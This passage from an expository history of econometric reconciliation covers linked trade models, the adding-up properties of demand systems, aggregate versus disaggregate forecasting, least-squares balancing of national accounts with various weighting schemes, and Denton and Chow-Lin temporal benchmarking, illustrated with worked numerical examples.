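| A | | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| B | 70 | | 24 | 94 |
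| C | 30 | 40 | | 70 |
| Total imports | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 |

Suppliers' shares of each country's import market could change as one supplier's goods became more expensive than another's, provided that the shares still summed to one. Each country's import price was an average of its suppliers' export prices, weighted by their market shares. If the weights are the current shares, the value of world imports equals the value of world exports.

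But exports and imports depend on each other, because higher exports raise a country's income, which raises its imports and so other countries' exports. The computer therefore solved the models repeatedly. According to Pérez García, each national model produces imports and export prices, the trade table turns these into exports and import prices for every country, and the national models run again with the new values until the numbers settle.

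Johnson and Klein compared national forecasts for 1973 to 1975 before and after linking. Linking usually changed a country's forecast GDP by under 1 percent in the first year but often by 3 percent or more by the third. It lowered export forecasts more often than it raised them, which suggests that the national teams had been too optimistic about foreign demand. Johnson and Klein also lowered 1974 growth by about one percentage point in nearly every national model. In the linked system, growth fell by about one and a half times as much, because each country's lower imports reduced its partners' exports. These experiments compared forecasts only with other forecasts, so they show how much the identity mattered but not whether the linked forecasts were more accurate.

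Maxi-LINK in effect treated the import equations as fully correct and calculated exports as the residual. If A's imports in the table are 10 too high, B's exports will be 7 too high and C's 3 too high, however well forecasters in B and C understand their own exporters.

Recorded trade does not satisfy the identity either, because import figures usually include insurance and freight and export figures do not. Ranuzzi (1982), in *The bilateral trade linkages of the Eurolink Model*, ignored this difference when linking the European Commission's models of France, Germany, Italy and Britain. Statistical offices also did not publish a price for each pair of trading countries. If a modeller used a country's average export price instead, the imports from separate suppliers no longer summed to total imports, so Ranuzzi built new price indices from detailed trade data. He also cited earlier work by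 the economist Anton Barten, who had obtained acceptable estimates by imposing constraints on the coefficients. Barten had worked on a similar problem in household budgets, where spending on food, clothing and rent must sum to the family's total spending.

### Spending equations that sum to total spending

In his 1954 book on British consumers, Stone fitted a separate equation for each commodity, relating the logarithm of the quantity bought to the logarithms of income and prices. According to *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)*, he had only 19 annual observations but could tailor each equation to its commodity. The equation for beer, for example, included the beer's strength.

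Logarithmic equations of this kind do not add up. Suppose a household spends 50 on food and 50 on everything else. When its total spending rises by 1 percent, food spending rises by 0.5 percent and other spending by 1.5 percent. These elasticities add up for a small change. But if total spending doubles to 200, the equations predict 70.7 for food and 141.4 for the rest, or 212.1 altogether.

David Worswick and Champernowne, Stone's co-author of 1942, discussed the requirement that such equations violate in *A Note on the Adding-Up Criterion*, published in the mid-1950s. The criterion is that the fitted amounts for separate goods must sum to total spending. Stone met it in a second work of 1954, a paper on what he called the linear expenditure system. Let $s_i$ be spending on good $i$, $p_i$ its price and $t$ total spending. Then

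$$s_i = p_i\gamma_i + \beta_i\Big(t - \sum_k p_k\gamma_k\Big), \qquad \sum_i \beta_i = 1.$$

One can read $\gamma_i$ as the quantity of good $i$ that the household buys first, before dividing its remaining money among the goods in the proportions $\beta_i$. Suppose these first purchases cost 40 for food, 30 for housing and 10 for other goods, out of a budget of 100. The household divides the remaining 20 in the proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it spends 44, 36 and 20 in total on the three goods. If food prices rise by 10 percent, the first purchases cost 84 and only 16 is left. Spending becomes 47.2, 34.8 and 18, which still sums to 100.

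Stone derived this form from spending equations that were linear in prices and total spending, imposing the requirements of demand theory algebraically. Klein and Herman Rubin had worked out the underlying theory in 1947, but Deaton points out in his entry on Stone that nobody before Stone had tried to estimate the parameters of a utility function. The system's coherence came with a strong assumption about behaviour. When each good takes a small part of the budget, the response of demand to a good's own price must be roughly proportional to its response to income. If spending on restaurant meals is twice as sensitive to income as spending on shoes, it must also be about twice as sensitive to price. Deaton later criticised the wider class of models with this property in *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences*.

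A simpler way to make spending forecasts add up required no theory of demand. Forecasters could use ordinary least squares to fit every equation with the same explanatory variables, including total spending.

To see why this works, let the matrix $Z$ hold the regressors, with one row for each year and one column for each variable. Let $s_i$ now be the list of yearly spending on good $i$, and $t$ the list of yearly totals. The least-squares coefficients for good $i$ are

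$$b_i = (Z'Z)^{-1}Z's_i.$$

Add these up over all the goods. The spending lists sum to $t$, so

$$\sum_i b_i = (Z'Z)^{-1}Z't.$$

But $t$ is itself a column of $Z$. We can write it as $t = Zd$, where $d$ has a 1 in the position of total spending and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

$$\sum_i b_i = (Z'Z)^{-1}Z'Zd = d.$$

The coefficients on total spending sum to one across the equations, and the coefficients on every other variable, including the constant, sum to zero. For a new year with regressors $z$, the forecasts therefore sum to $z'd$, the total spending the forecaster entered, whether or not the equations are true.

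The method also saved labour when people did the arithmetic by hand. Hendry cites a 1929 estimate that a regression with four variables and 30 observations took about eight hours. With shared regressors, a clerk had to invert $Z'Z$ only once for all the goods.

Three years of invented data are enough to check the result. Total spending is 100, 200 and 300, food spending is 60, 90 and 150, and other spending is 40, 110 and 150. Least squares gives

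$$\text{food} = 10 + 0.45t, \qquad \text{other} = -10 + 0.55t.$$

For a total of 400, the forecasts are 190 and 210. If the forecaster considers the constant of −10 unimportant and drops it from the second equation, the refitted equation is other = 0.507$t$, which gives 202.9. The two forecasts then sum to 392.9 instead of 400, so dropping the constant breaks the identity.

Adding a variable to only one equation also stops the forecasts from adding up to the total. If temperature appears only in the equation for heating, a cold winter raises the forecast for heating and no other forecast falls to offset it. Putting temperature in every equation restores the sum, but the forecaster must then estimate its effect even on shoes and newspapers. With 19 years of data, a forecaster can't reliably estimate many such coefficients.

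The errors of these equations have a peculiar property. In the example, the food equation misses the three observations by 5, −10 and 5, and the other equation misses them by −5, 10 and −5. Because the total is given, overspending on one item means underspending elsewhere, and the errors sum to zero every year. If the error variance for food is 4, the covariance matrix must be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

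This matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse, because each row is the negative of the other. The matrix is singular for any number of goods, since every row sums to zero. Economists may want to use generalized least squares, for example to impose a restriction that links several equations, but the usual formula requires the inverse.

In 1969, the Australian economist Alan Powell wrote about estimation when "allocating predetermined aggregates", and Barten estimated a complete system of demand equations by maximum likelihood. Economists usually drop one equation, estimate the others, and recover the last by subtraction. The last equation of an allocation model holds no separate information, and Barten showed that the maximum likelihood estimates are the same whichever equation is dropped. The choice of residual does matter in the profits example, because a separate equation for profits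 could have used information that the wage equation lacked.

For the same reason, such a model offers nothing for Stone's adjustment formula to work on, because its forecasts have no discrepancies.

### Forecast the total, or add up forecasts of the parts?

An allocation model still needs a forecast of the total. If the forecaster in the example predicts total spending of 400 and the actual total is 410, the food forecast will tend to be 4.5 too low and the other forecast 5.5 too low. Economists disagreed about whether it was more accurate to predict the total directly or to predict each part separately and add up the results.

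The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil set out the main difficulty with forecasting from totals in *Linear Aggregation of Economic Relations* (1954). Suppose northern households spend 90 percent of any extra income and southern households spend 50 percent. If their incomes have always risen by equal amounts, an equation fitted to national data will estimate that households spend 70 percent. If income then rises by 20, all of it in the north, the national equation predicts that consumption will rise by 14, but it rises by 18. Separate equations for the two regions would have given the right answer. The national equation fails because its coefficient depends on who receives the income as well as on how people behave.

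Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches replied in *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960) that economists do not know the equations for the parts as well as this example assumes. A firm's investment may depend on the general state of business, which an equation for that firm is likely to leave out. Data on small units also contain more errors. Using figures on investment by large American companies and on regional demand for fertiliser, Grunfeld and Griliches found that an equation for the total could fit it as well as the sum of separate equations did. They compared fit to past data, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of forecasts.

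Their argument is strongest when the separate equations all have the same error. Suppose a forecaster adds up ten forecasts, each with a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and the sum has a typical error of 3.2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the sum is 7.4. A direct forecast of the total with a typical error of 5 would be worse than the sum in the first case and better in the second.

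Guy Orcutt, Harold Watts and John Edwards took the opposite side in *Data Aggregation and Information Loss* (1968). Using simulated data, for which they knew the true behaviour of the parts, they found that adding up the data before estimation wasted much of the information. Twenty years of annual data provide 20 observations for one nation but 1,000 for 50 regions, and differences among the regions help to separate one influence from another. But their simulation had neither the missing variables nor the bad data that worried Grunfeld and Griliches.

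In most tests on business data, forecasting the parts separately was more accurate than forecasting the total directly. Dunn, Williams and DeChaine (1976) studied telephone demand in local areas and found that adding up forecasts for smaller areas was more accurate than forecasting the larger area directly. In the same year, Daniel Collins compared the two approaches for 96 companies and found that models of their separate lines of business gave better forecasts of sales and profits than models of each company as a whole.

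Helmut Lütkepohl's *Forecasting Contemporaneously Aggregated Vector ARMA Processes* (1984) explained why neither forecasting a total directly nor adding up forecasts of its parts should be expected to be more accurate in every case. A forecaster who knows exactly how all the parts move together, and uses the past of every part to predict each one, cannot do worse on average than someone who uses only the past of the total, because the past of the total contains no information that the parts lack. Someone who forecasts each part from its own past alone has no such guarantee.

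Two artificial cases make the difference concrete. Take a slow-moving series that keeps 90 percent of its value from one month to the next and receives a new shock with a variance of 1. Take also pure noise with a variance of 4, which nobody can predict. In the first case, sales in the north follow the slow series and sales in the south are noise. In the second, the slow series drives total sales, but customers also switch at random between north and south, so the noise raises one region's sales and lowers the other's by the same amount. The average squared errors in forecasting next month's total are:

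| | From the total's past | Each region from its own past, then summed | Both regions' pasts used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow north, noisy south | 6.12 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Customers switch regions | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.00 |

In the first case, noise from the south hides the predictable series when sales are added up. In the second, adding up sales removes the noise, and a forecaster who looks at each region alone does more than twice as badly.

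Using all the series together is best in both cases, but only because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the true model. A model in which each of ten series depends on the last two values of all ten has 200 coefficients, and twenty years of quarterly data provide 80 observations per series. Lütkepohl found that when forecasters must estimate the coefficients, the simpler methods can be more accurate.

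The largest early comparison, Dangerfield and Morris (1992), took 178 monthly series from a forecasting competition and added them together in every possible pair, which gave 15,753 totals. For about 74 percent of the totals, forecasting the two series separately was more accurate than forecasting the total directly. However, most of the pairs had no economic connection, so few had offsetting changes like those caused by customers switching regions. Such changes are common in real accounts, because reclassifying a purchase changes two categories but not the total.

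## 1960 to 2012: balancing large accounts and choosing the weights

The spending equations of the 1950s gave forecasts that added up only because the data behind them already added up. Stone faced the same requirement on a larger scale after 1960, when he and Alan Brown began a project at Cambridge to model the British economy industry by industry. Such a model needs a table of what every industry sells to every other industry and to households, government and foreigners. Statisticians compile the table from dozens of sources, and the first draft seldom balances.

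Least squares took too much arithmetic for a table of that size, so many compilers used a simpler procedure called RAS. The compiler fixes the row and column totals, scales the entries in each row to match the row's total, does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until the entries stop changing. Suppose the rows of a small table are (40, 60) and (20, 80), but the row totals should be 110 and 100 and the column totals 65 and 145. RAS ends with about (44.6, 65.4) and (20.4, 79.6). Chen (2010), in *Reconciling the System of U.S. Accounts*, objects that RAS ignores how uncertain each entry is. Scaling a row changes a census figure and a guess in that row by the same percentage.

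### Byron's way around the arithmetic

Ray Byron made least squares practical for large tables in *The Estimation of Large Social Account Matrices* (1978). He treated the least-squares score as a quadratic loss, a penalty that the compiler attaches to changing the initial numbers. Minimising it leads to the 1942 formula, which one can split into two steps:

$$(CWC')\lambda = C\hat{y} - r, \qquad \tilde{y} = \hat{y} - WC'\lambda.$$

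Almost all the work lies in finding $\lambda$, which holds one multiplier for each constraint. Take five figures and two constraints, that consumption plus other spending equals GDP and that GDP equals wages plus profits:

| | Initial | Variance | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 62 | 4 | 61 |
| Other spending | 40 | 8 | 38 |
| GDP | 100 | 4 | 99 |
| Wages | 60 | 2 | 61 |
| Profits | 35 | 6 | 38 |

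Spending exceeds GDP by 2, and GDP exceeds incomes by 5. The equations for the multipliers are

$$16\lambda_1 - 4\lambda_2 = 2, \qquad -4\lambda_1 + 12\lambda_2 = 5,$$

where the −4 appears because GDP enters both constraints with opposite signs. The solution is $\lambda = (0.25, 0.5)$, which gives the adjusted figures in the table.

With two equations this is schoolwork, but a large table has hundreds. Byron used the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess at $\lambda$ round by round. Write $A = CWC'$ and start from $\lambda = 0$. The remaining error $g$ is then the list of discrepancies, and the first search direction $p$ is the same list. Each round consists of these calculations:

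$$\alpha = \frac{g'g}{p'Ap}, \qquad \lambda_{new} = \lambda + \alpha p, \qquad g_{new} = g - \alpha Ap,$$

$$\beta = \frac{g_{new}'g_{new}}{g'g}, \qquad p_{new} = g_{new} + \beta p.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the best distance to move along $p$, and $\beta$ adjusts the next direction so that the next move does not undo the last one. In the example, the first round has $\alpha = 29/284$ and gives $\lambda = (0.204, 0.511)$, which shrinks the discrepancies from 2 and 5 to 0.77 and −0.31. The second round reaches the exact answer. Without rounding errors, the method takes at most as many rounds as there are constraints.

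The computer needs only the product $Ap$, so it does not invert or store $A$. It can find $Ap$ by calculating $C'p$, multiplying each entry by its variance, and adding up the results along the accounts. In a square table of accounts, each entry belongs to one row and one column, so calculating $C'p$ takes one subtraction per entry.

Byron doubted, however, that the weights should be interpreted statistically. A compiler who judges a profits figure to be accurate to within 10 percent has usually not repeated the measurement, as a surveyor would. If $W$ records only how reluctant the compiler is to change each number, the balanced accounts may still be a sensible compromise, but the compiler cannot claim that balancing has lowered the variance of the estimates. That result requires $W$ to be the covariance matrix of the actual errors. Frederick van der Ploeg later gave the formula a Bayesian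 interpretation, in which $W$ describes how strongly the compiler believes each initial figure.

### Weights from the compilers' judgement

Stone used weights based on judgement when he balanced the British accounts for 1969. His adjustment removed discrepancies such as −£1,055 million and +£1,002 million. According to *A Monte Carlo Study of Alternative Approaches to Balancing the National Accounts*, a Bank of England paper by D. M. Egginton, Stone took his reliabilities from a 1968 source by Rita Maurice, who had graded figures as accurate to within 3 percent, to within 3 to 10 percent, or worse.

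Martin Weale, a Cambridge economist, showed in 1988 that these grades were inconsistent if the errors were independent. Suppose, for example, that GDP is 100 and is graded "within 3 percent". Its components are consumption of 60 and government spending of 20, each with a margin of 3 percent, investment of 20 with a margin of 10 percent, and exports and imports of 30 each with margins of 5 percent. The components' margins are therefore 1.8, 0.6, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If the errors are independent, the margin for GDP is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 3.5, more than the 3 implied by its grade. Negative covariances between the components would remove the contradiction, but nobody had published any.

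Barker, van der Ploeg and Weale (1984), in *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom*, used much more detail, balancing 262 accounts for 1975. They wanted consistent data for estimating a model of many industries, and they too used subjective reliabilities, which they derived from Maurice's grades. For comparison, they also balanced the accounts with "neutral" weights that reflected only the size of each figure. The two sets of accounts differed substantially, so the compilers' opinions had a large effect on the published result.

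In 1989, Britain's Central Statistical Office (CSO) published a trial balancing of the accounts for 1985 to 1987. *Balancing the National Accounts* (Dunn and Egginton, 1990), another Bank of England paper, describes how the office set its weights. The CSO asked the compilers of each series for a range that would contain the true figure with 90 percent probability. If the errors are normally distributed, a range of plus or minus £500 million implies a standard error of about £304 million. The CSO set all the covariances to zero. Before balancing, it also adjusted some series for suspected defects whose correction the compilers considered too subjective for the official statistics.

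Asking for ranges avoided the contradictions in Maurice's broad grades, but Egginton points out that some compilers are more pessimistic than others. If two series are equally good and one compiler states a range twice as wide as the other's, balancing adjusts the cautious compiler's series four times as much to close any gap between them. Other users had no judgements of their own to draw on. P. Crossman, for example, balanced Australia's accounts in 1988 using Stone's ratios, which came from British data.

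Kenny (1991), in *Work on Balanced Accounts in the CSO*, noted that official publications had still made little use of the method. Weale (1991) attributed this to the difficulty of computation, writing that people would probably take balanced accounts for granted if least squares had been computable in 1942. This explains how other practices became established, but not why most statistical offices kept them once computers were cheap.

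### Weights from revisions and from the accounts themselves

Statistical offices revise their figures as better data arrive, and the size of past revisions is some evidence of how reliable the figures are. Weale used this evidence in a 1985 study of the American accounts. Egginton objected that revisions reveal only the errors that somebody later corrects. If a survey misses small builders every year, the investment figure may hardly change and will look reliable. Revisions also become less relevant as figures age, because an old figure has already had most of its corrections. Forecasters have an easier task because they can eventually compare a forecast with the outcome, while compilers never learn the true value of consumption.

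In 1989, Weale proposed estimating the weights from the accounts to be balanced. At first sight this seems hopeless, because the figures for profits may fluctuate a great deal while being perfectly accurate. But the true values satisfy the constraints, so true fluctuations do not affect the discrepancies. With $\hat{y} = y + e$ and $Cy = 0$ in every period, $C\hat{y} = Ce$. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, it follows that

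$$\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, C\hat{y}) = \text{Cov}(y + e, Ce) = WC', \qquad \text{Var}(C\hat{y}) = CWC'.$$

The adjustment formula requires only these two matrices, and a statistician can estimate both from past figures without knowing $W$ itself.

For example, suppose GDP has two measures, income and expenditure. True GDP varies around its average with a variance of 100, while the errors have variances of 1 for income and 4 for expenditure. The gap between the measures has a variance of 5, and its covariance with income is 1. The formula therefore corrects income by one-fifth of the gap and expenditure by four-fifths, which correctly divides the gap in proportion to the error variances. Judged by their total variances, 101 and 104, the two measures would wrongly appear about equally reliable.

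The calculation fails when errors are related to the true values. Suppose the income measure also misses 5 percent of whatever people earn. Its covariance with the gap becomes −3.75, and the variance of the gap becomes 5.25. If income is now 7 below expenditure, the formula lowers expenditure by 12 and income by 5, although income is the measure that misses part of the economy. This happens because missing some activity makes measured income less volatile, and the formula treats lower volatility as greater reliability. Dunn and Egginton give the general condition for a balanced figure to lie outside the two measurements, which is that the covariance the formula assigns to their errors must exceed one of the two variances.

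Weale proposed regressing each series on variables that might explain the bias and calculating the weights from the residuals. It does not matter if the regressions also remove some true movement, provided they do so consistently across all the series. Dunn and Egginton objected that an analyst has too many possible variables to choose from and no good way to tell whether the choice is right. The regression explains the observed series, not its error, so a variable unrelated to the error may look highly significant. The explanatory variables may also contain measurement errors.

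Dunn and Egginton proposed a simpler filter, which calculates the trend in each quarter as 25% of the previous quarter's value, 50% of the current value and 25% of the next. If a series runs 100, 104, 102, the trend in the middle quarter is 102.5 and the deviation is 1.5. The variances and covariances of these deviations form $W$. The method assumes that slow-moving errors are related to the true values and rapid ones are not, which Dunn and Egginton admitted was as arbitrary as Weale's assumption. It also makes a series with a large but steady error look reliable.

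Dunn and Egginton applied the filter to British quarterly accounts for 1980 to 1988. It raised the expenditure measure of real GDP in 1988 by about £6 billion, and its growth that year from 2.6 to 4.1 percent. The average of the official measures had already shown growth of 3.8 percent. The filter also cut the year's current account deficit from £14.7 billion to £11.4 billion. Inventory changes appeared to be the least reliable part of spending, followed by imports, and government consumption the most reliable. The filter lowered the estimate of consumer spending in 1988 by £1.7 billion, even though it raised total spending. They thought this was because the household accounts had a discrepancy of £24 billion, which pulled consumption down.

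Dunn and Egginton also checked whether the method had merely made the largest changes to the most volatile series. The correlation between volatility and the average size of the adjustment was 0.79, a little higher than they had hoped. The official compilers had calculated some financial figures by subtraction, so the errors in those figures already satisfied some of the identities and disappeared from the calculation along with the true movements. This produced large, implausible adjustments that offset one another, which Dunn and Egginton avoided by setting many covariances to zero. They found that covariances affected both the size and the direction of the adjustments. Van der Ploeg had argued that ignoring covariances was sometimes a tolerable approximation.

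The Bank and the CSO both attributed most errors to the financial accounts, but their results conflicted in many details. No one could tell from real accounts which results were right.

### The Bank of England's simulation

To compare the methods, Egginton took a condensed set of British accounts for 1979 to 1988 that already balanced and treated its figures as the true values. The set had 64 variables, 21 of them logarithms. Value equals volume times price, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Egginton gave each independently measured figure a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percent of its average value, balanced the accounts, and repeated this 500 times. The errors came in pairs with opposite signs. Some experiments also included a bias that stayed the same in all 500 repetitions.

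The "subjective" method had a generous test, because its imaginary analysts knew the true variances of the random errors. The analysts who used regressions knew exactly which variables determined the bias, although not by how much. Those who used the trend filter knew neither. The table shows for how many of 69 variables the average balanced figure was statistically indistinguishable from the true one:

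| Source of the weights | Errors with bias | Errors without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective (true variances) | 9 | 69 |
| Trend filter | 8 | 26 |
| Regression | 5 | 32 |

When the figures were biased, every method did badly. An extra £1 million of bias in a figure added between £0.97 million and £1.03 million to its average error after balancing, so balancing left the biases almost unchanged. Egginton also tried estimating the bias by regression and subtracting it before balancing. This raised the number of successes from 5 to 12, but it also raised the average error from about 5 percent to more than 13 percent, because the regressions did not separate the bias from true movements. For nominal GDP in early 1984, the estimated bias was −£2,391 million, while the actual bias was −£760 million.

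The perfect score of 69 was easy to achieve, because any fixed set of weights gives the right answer on average if errors average zero. The mistake caused by one set of errors cancels the mistake caused by its opposite. The trend and regression methods failed because they calculated new weights from each new set of erroneous data, so their mistakes did not cancel.

A better test of the weights is how widely the balanced figures scatter around their average. Without bias, balancing with the true variances reduced the scatter of 35 of the 43 variables that Egginton compared. It cut the typical error in the income measure of GDP from about £3.5 billion to £1.7 billion. The regression method increased the scatter of 56 percent of the variables, and the trend method increased it for 70 percent. For most variables, balancing with the Bank's own filter was therefore worse than leaving the accounts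 unbalanced.

Egginton also found that doubling the assumed error in the income measure of GDP raised the scatter of its balanced value by only about 1 percent. This suggests that judged weights need not be very precise, but Egginton changed only one variance and called the conclusion tentative. Balanced values could be much less accurate if a compiler misjudged many variances and ignored the covariances.

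All the methods did poorly with bias, which Egginton thought more likely in practice, so Egginton recommended the trend filter as the cheapest. That makes sense for an office that must publish balanced accounts whatever their quality, but if an office has a choice, the results are a better argument for spending the money on finding the biases. Egginton suggested that estimated weights might at least help with this by showing where a larger survey would do the most good.

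### American accounts and measured sampling errors

Baoline Chen at BEA searched the surveys behind the accounts for better evidence of reliability. *A Balanced System of Industry Accounts for the U.S.* (Chen 2006) balanced the 1997 accounts for 65 industries and 69 groups of commodities. The system had 10,062 variables and 135 constraints, and a computer solved it in less than a second.

BEA's earlier four-step procedure for reconciling these accounts divided the discrepancy between GDP and gross domestic income among industries according to their operating surpluses, averaged the result with a second estimate for each industry, and corrected some industries by hand. Chen objected that the division attributed most of the discrepancy to industries with large surpluses, with little support in the data.

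The Census Bureau and the tax authorities could supply sampling errors for many of their figures. But BEA's staff had adjusted the raw data for tax evasion, double counting and differences of definition, and nobody had measured the errors in those adjustments. Some of the corrections for misreported income were based on a study of 1976 data. Chen sorted the adjustments into three grades and gave them standard errors of 10, 20 and 30 percent, so the method still relied heavily on judgement. Chen also gave complete counts, such as the Economic Census, a sampling error of zero, which is correct, but a complete count can still contain misreported figures.

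The weights made a large difference to some industries. In electrical equipment, the sum of purchased inputs and income exceeded the initial output figure by 33 percent. The estimated variances of output, inputs and income were roughly in the ratio 1 to 8 to 307, so Chen's method raised output by 0.2 percent and cut inputs by 2 percent and income by 44 percent. Neutral weights, which depended only on the size of each figure, raised output by 3 percent and cut inputs by 18 percent and income by 19 percent. They also assigned $36 billion of the national discrepancy to real estate because it was the largest industry.

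Gaps this large often have an identifiable cause. In rental and leasing, Chen traced a large gap to royalties that appeared in both the tax data and the Economic Census. The compiler should remove the double-counted amount from one figure, but balancing would spread it across several.

In the 1997 exercise, Chen treated the spending figures as final, which is equivalent to giving them no error at all. The 2010 paper dropped this assumption and balanced the 2002 accounts, in which spending exceeded income by $181 billion. Chen compared weights based on variances, on standard errors and on size alone, with these results in billions of dollars:

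| Weights | Income raised by | Spending lowered by | Balanced GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 166 | 15 | 10,657 |
| Standard errors | 138 | 43 | 10,629 |
| Size alone | 103 | 79 | 10,593 |

The choice of weights changes the GDP estimate by $64 billion, or 0.6 percent. All three sets of accounts balance exactly, so balance is no reason to prefer one over the others.

Chen also applied a test that Byron had proposed in 1996 for bias in the initial figures. It compares the discrepancies with the size that $W$ predicts:

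$$(C\hat{y} - r)'(CWC')^{-1}(C\hat{y} - r).$$

If the figures are unbiased, the errors are normal and $W$ is right, this number should be close to the number of constraints. In the five-figure example, it is 2 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.5 = 3, with two constraints, and a value at least that large would arise 22 percent of the time. Chen obtained 159.9 with 134 constraints and reported a p-value of 0.937, but that is the probability of a smaller value. The test requires the probability of a larger one, which is about 6 percent, so the accounts narrowly passed at the usual 5 percent level. The result also depends on the judged margins, since a compiler can make any discrepancy look ordinary by assuming large enough errors.

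### What statistical offices do now

Most offices have not adopted the full method. Chen attributes this to the shortage of objective information on reliability, now that computing is no longer an obstacle. Chen lists Australia, Canada and Britain among the few countries that publish reconciled annual GDP. All three average the production, income and expenditure measures. BEA still publishes the discrepancy between its expenditure and income measures.

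Even when compilers use formal weights, they rely heavily on judgement. *Uncertainty measures for economic accounts* (2018) describes a practical application to supply and use tables in which national accounts specialists sort every series into classes from "least reliable" to "most reliable". These classes provide only relative weights.

The paper's simplified example shows why compilers balance in detail before they compare totals. An economy supplies 1,000 of industrial products and 500 of services, but the recorded uses are 1,100 and 450. GDP is 1,040 when measured by spending and 990 when measured by income. A compiler who looked only at GDP would see the gap of 50 but not know that it combines a shortfall of 100 in the supply of industrial products with an excess of 50 in services.

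Compilers also have to prevent the adjustment from producing impossible figures, such as negative sales. They can require every entry to be positive, but then the 1942 formula no longer gives the answer, and the variances of the adjusted figures become hard to calculate in a large system. *Uncertainty measures for economic accounts* proposes summarising the uncertainty of a whole set of accounts in one number, such as one based on the sum of the variances, so that an office can compare adjustment methods. In the five-figure example, balancing lowers that sum from 24 to 13.1. The measures leave out bias, which an office can rarely estimate.

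## 1971 to 2000: from estimates of the past to forecasts that must meet a total

Even when a year's accounts balance, its quarterly figures may not add up to the annual total, because quarterly figures usually come from small, quick surveys and annual figures from larger, slower ones. In 1971, economists published two methods for removing this discrepancy, and statisticians soon used both for recent quarters that had no annual total yet. Forecasters then applied the same mathematics to the future. If a finance ministry has already fixed next year's budget, for example, a forecaster can require the four quarterly forecasts of spending to sum to it.

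### Keeping the movements between quarters

The simplest remedy is to scale all four quarters of a year by the same percentage. The IMF's *Benchmarking and Reconciliation*, another chapter of its manual on quarterly accounts, shows why compilers should avoid this. In its example, a quarterly index rises by 2.7 percent in 2011 and 3.8 percent in 2012, while more reliable annual data show growth of 4.0 and 2.0 percent. The table gives the percentage change from the previous quarter:

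| | Index | Scaled year by year | Denton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, first quarter | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2012, first quarter | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Scaling puts the whole correction into the first quarter of each year. In early 2012 it produces a fall in output that appears in neither source.

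The Canadian economist Frank Denton proposed in 1971 that the adjustments should change as little as possible from one quarter to the next. Let $d_t = \tilde{y}_t - \hat{y}_t$ be the adjustment to quarter $t$. The compiler minimises

$$d_1^2 + (d_2 - d_1)^2 + (d_3 - d_2)^2 + \dots \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\tilde{y} = r,$$

where each row of $C$ adds up the four quarters of one year and $r$ holds the annual totals. This version preserves absolute changes. The proportional version, which produced the last column of the table, smooths the ratio $\tilde{y}_t/\hat{y}_t$ instead and so comes close to preserving growth rates. Daalmans and Di Fonzo (2014) call it one of the most popular procedures of its kind.

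Denton's criterion is the generalized least squares score with a $W$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the smaller of $i$ and $j$. The errors would have this covariance matrix if each quarter's error were the previous quarter's error plus a new shock. But Denton chose the criterion to keep the series smooth and did not measure any errors. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, call a covariance matrix that comes from such a penalty "simply a statistical artifact".

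The first term, $d_1^2$, pulls the first adjustment towards zero, although the first quarter is usually no more reliable than the second. If a single year's quarters sum to 10 less than the annual total, Denton's original version adds 1.33, 2.33, 3.00 and 3.33, which changes every quarterly movement. Cholette (1984) modified the method in *Adjusting sub-annual series to yearly benchmarks* so that the adjusted series runs more nearly parallel to the original. Without the first term, the method adds 2.5 to each quarter and leaves the movements within the year unchanged.

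Denton's paper covered only past years, but compilers also need figures for the current one. The usual extension applies the adjustment ratio of the last benchmarked quarter to every later quarter. In the IMF example, this turns growth of 0.9 percent in the index for 2013 into 0.4 percent in the accounts, because the index had risen too fast in 2012. The compiler has in effect forecast that the index will keep overstating the level of output. If the compiler expects the divergence to be temporary, the IMF recommends forecasting next year's ratio explicitly.

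### Chow and Lin estimate quarters that nobody measured

Denton's method needs a preliminary figure for every quarter. Often the compiler has only annual totals for the series and quarterly data on a related one. Chow and Lin (1971), in *Best Linear Unbiased Interpolation, Distribution, and Extrapolation of Time Series*, estimated the missing quarters by regression.

Suppose a country measures construction output once a year and cement deliveries every quarter. Deliveries over three years are 40, 44 and 48, and construction output is 84, 80 and 100. The calculation goes as follows:

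1. Add up the quarterly deliveries to get annual figures.
2. Regress annual output on annual deliveries. Least squares without a constant gives output = 2 × deliveries, which predicts 80, 88 and 96.
3. Apply the same coefficient to the quarterly deliveries. If deliveries were 12 in each quarter of the third year, the preliminary output figures are 24 each.
4. Distribute the annual residuals, which are +4, −8 and +4, among the quarters of each year.

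In matrix form, let $Z$ hold the quarterly indicators and $W$ the covariance matrix of the quarterly errors around the regression. The annual regression has regressors $CZ$ and an error covariance matrix $CWC'$, so its generalized least squares coefficients are

$$b = \big[(CZ)'(CWC')^{-1}CZ\big]^{-1}(CZ)'(CWC')^{-1}r.$$

The final estimates are

$$\tilde{y} = Zb + WC'(CWC')^{-1}(r - CZb).$$

With $\hat{y} = Zb$, this is the adjustment formula of 1942, but the compiler now estimates the initial numbers from the same annual totals that the adjusted numbers must meet. Guerrero and Peña (2000) point out in *Linear Combination of Restrictions and Forecasts in Time Series Analysis* that the variance of the result therefore has an extra term for the uncertainty about $b$.

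The assumption about $W$ determines how step 4 works. If the quarterly errors are independent and equally variable, each quarter gets a quarter of its year's residual. The corrections are then +1 throughout the first year, −2 throughout the second and +1 throughout the third, with a jump of 3 at each year-end. This is the same fault that scaling produces. If the errors follow a random walk from an unknown starting level, the coefficient is still 2 in this example, but the corrections change gradually:

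| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0.82 | −0.24 |
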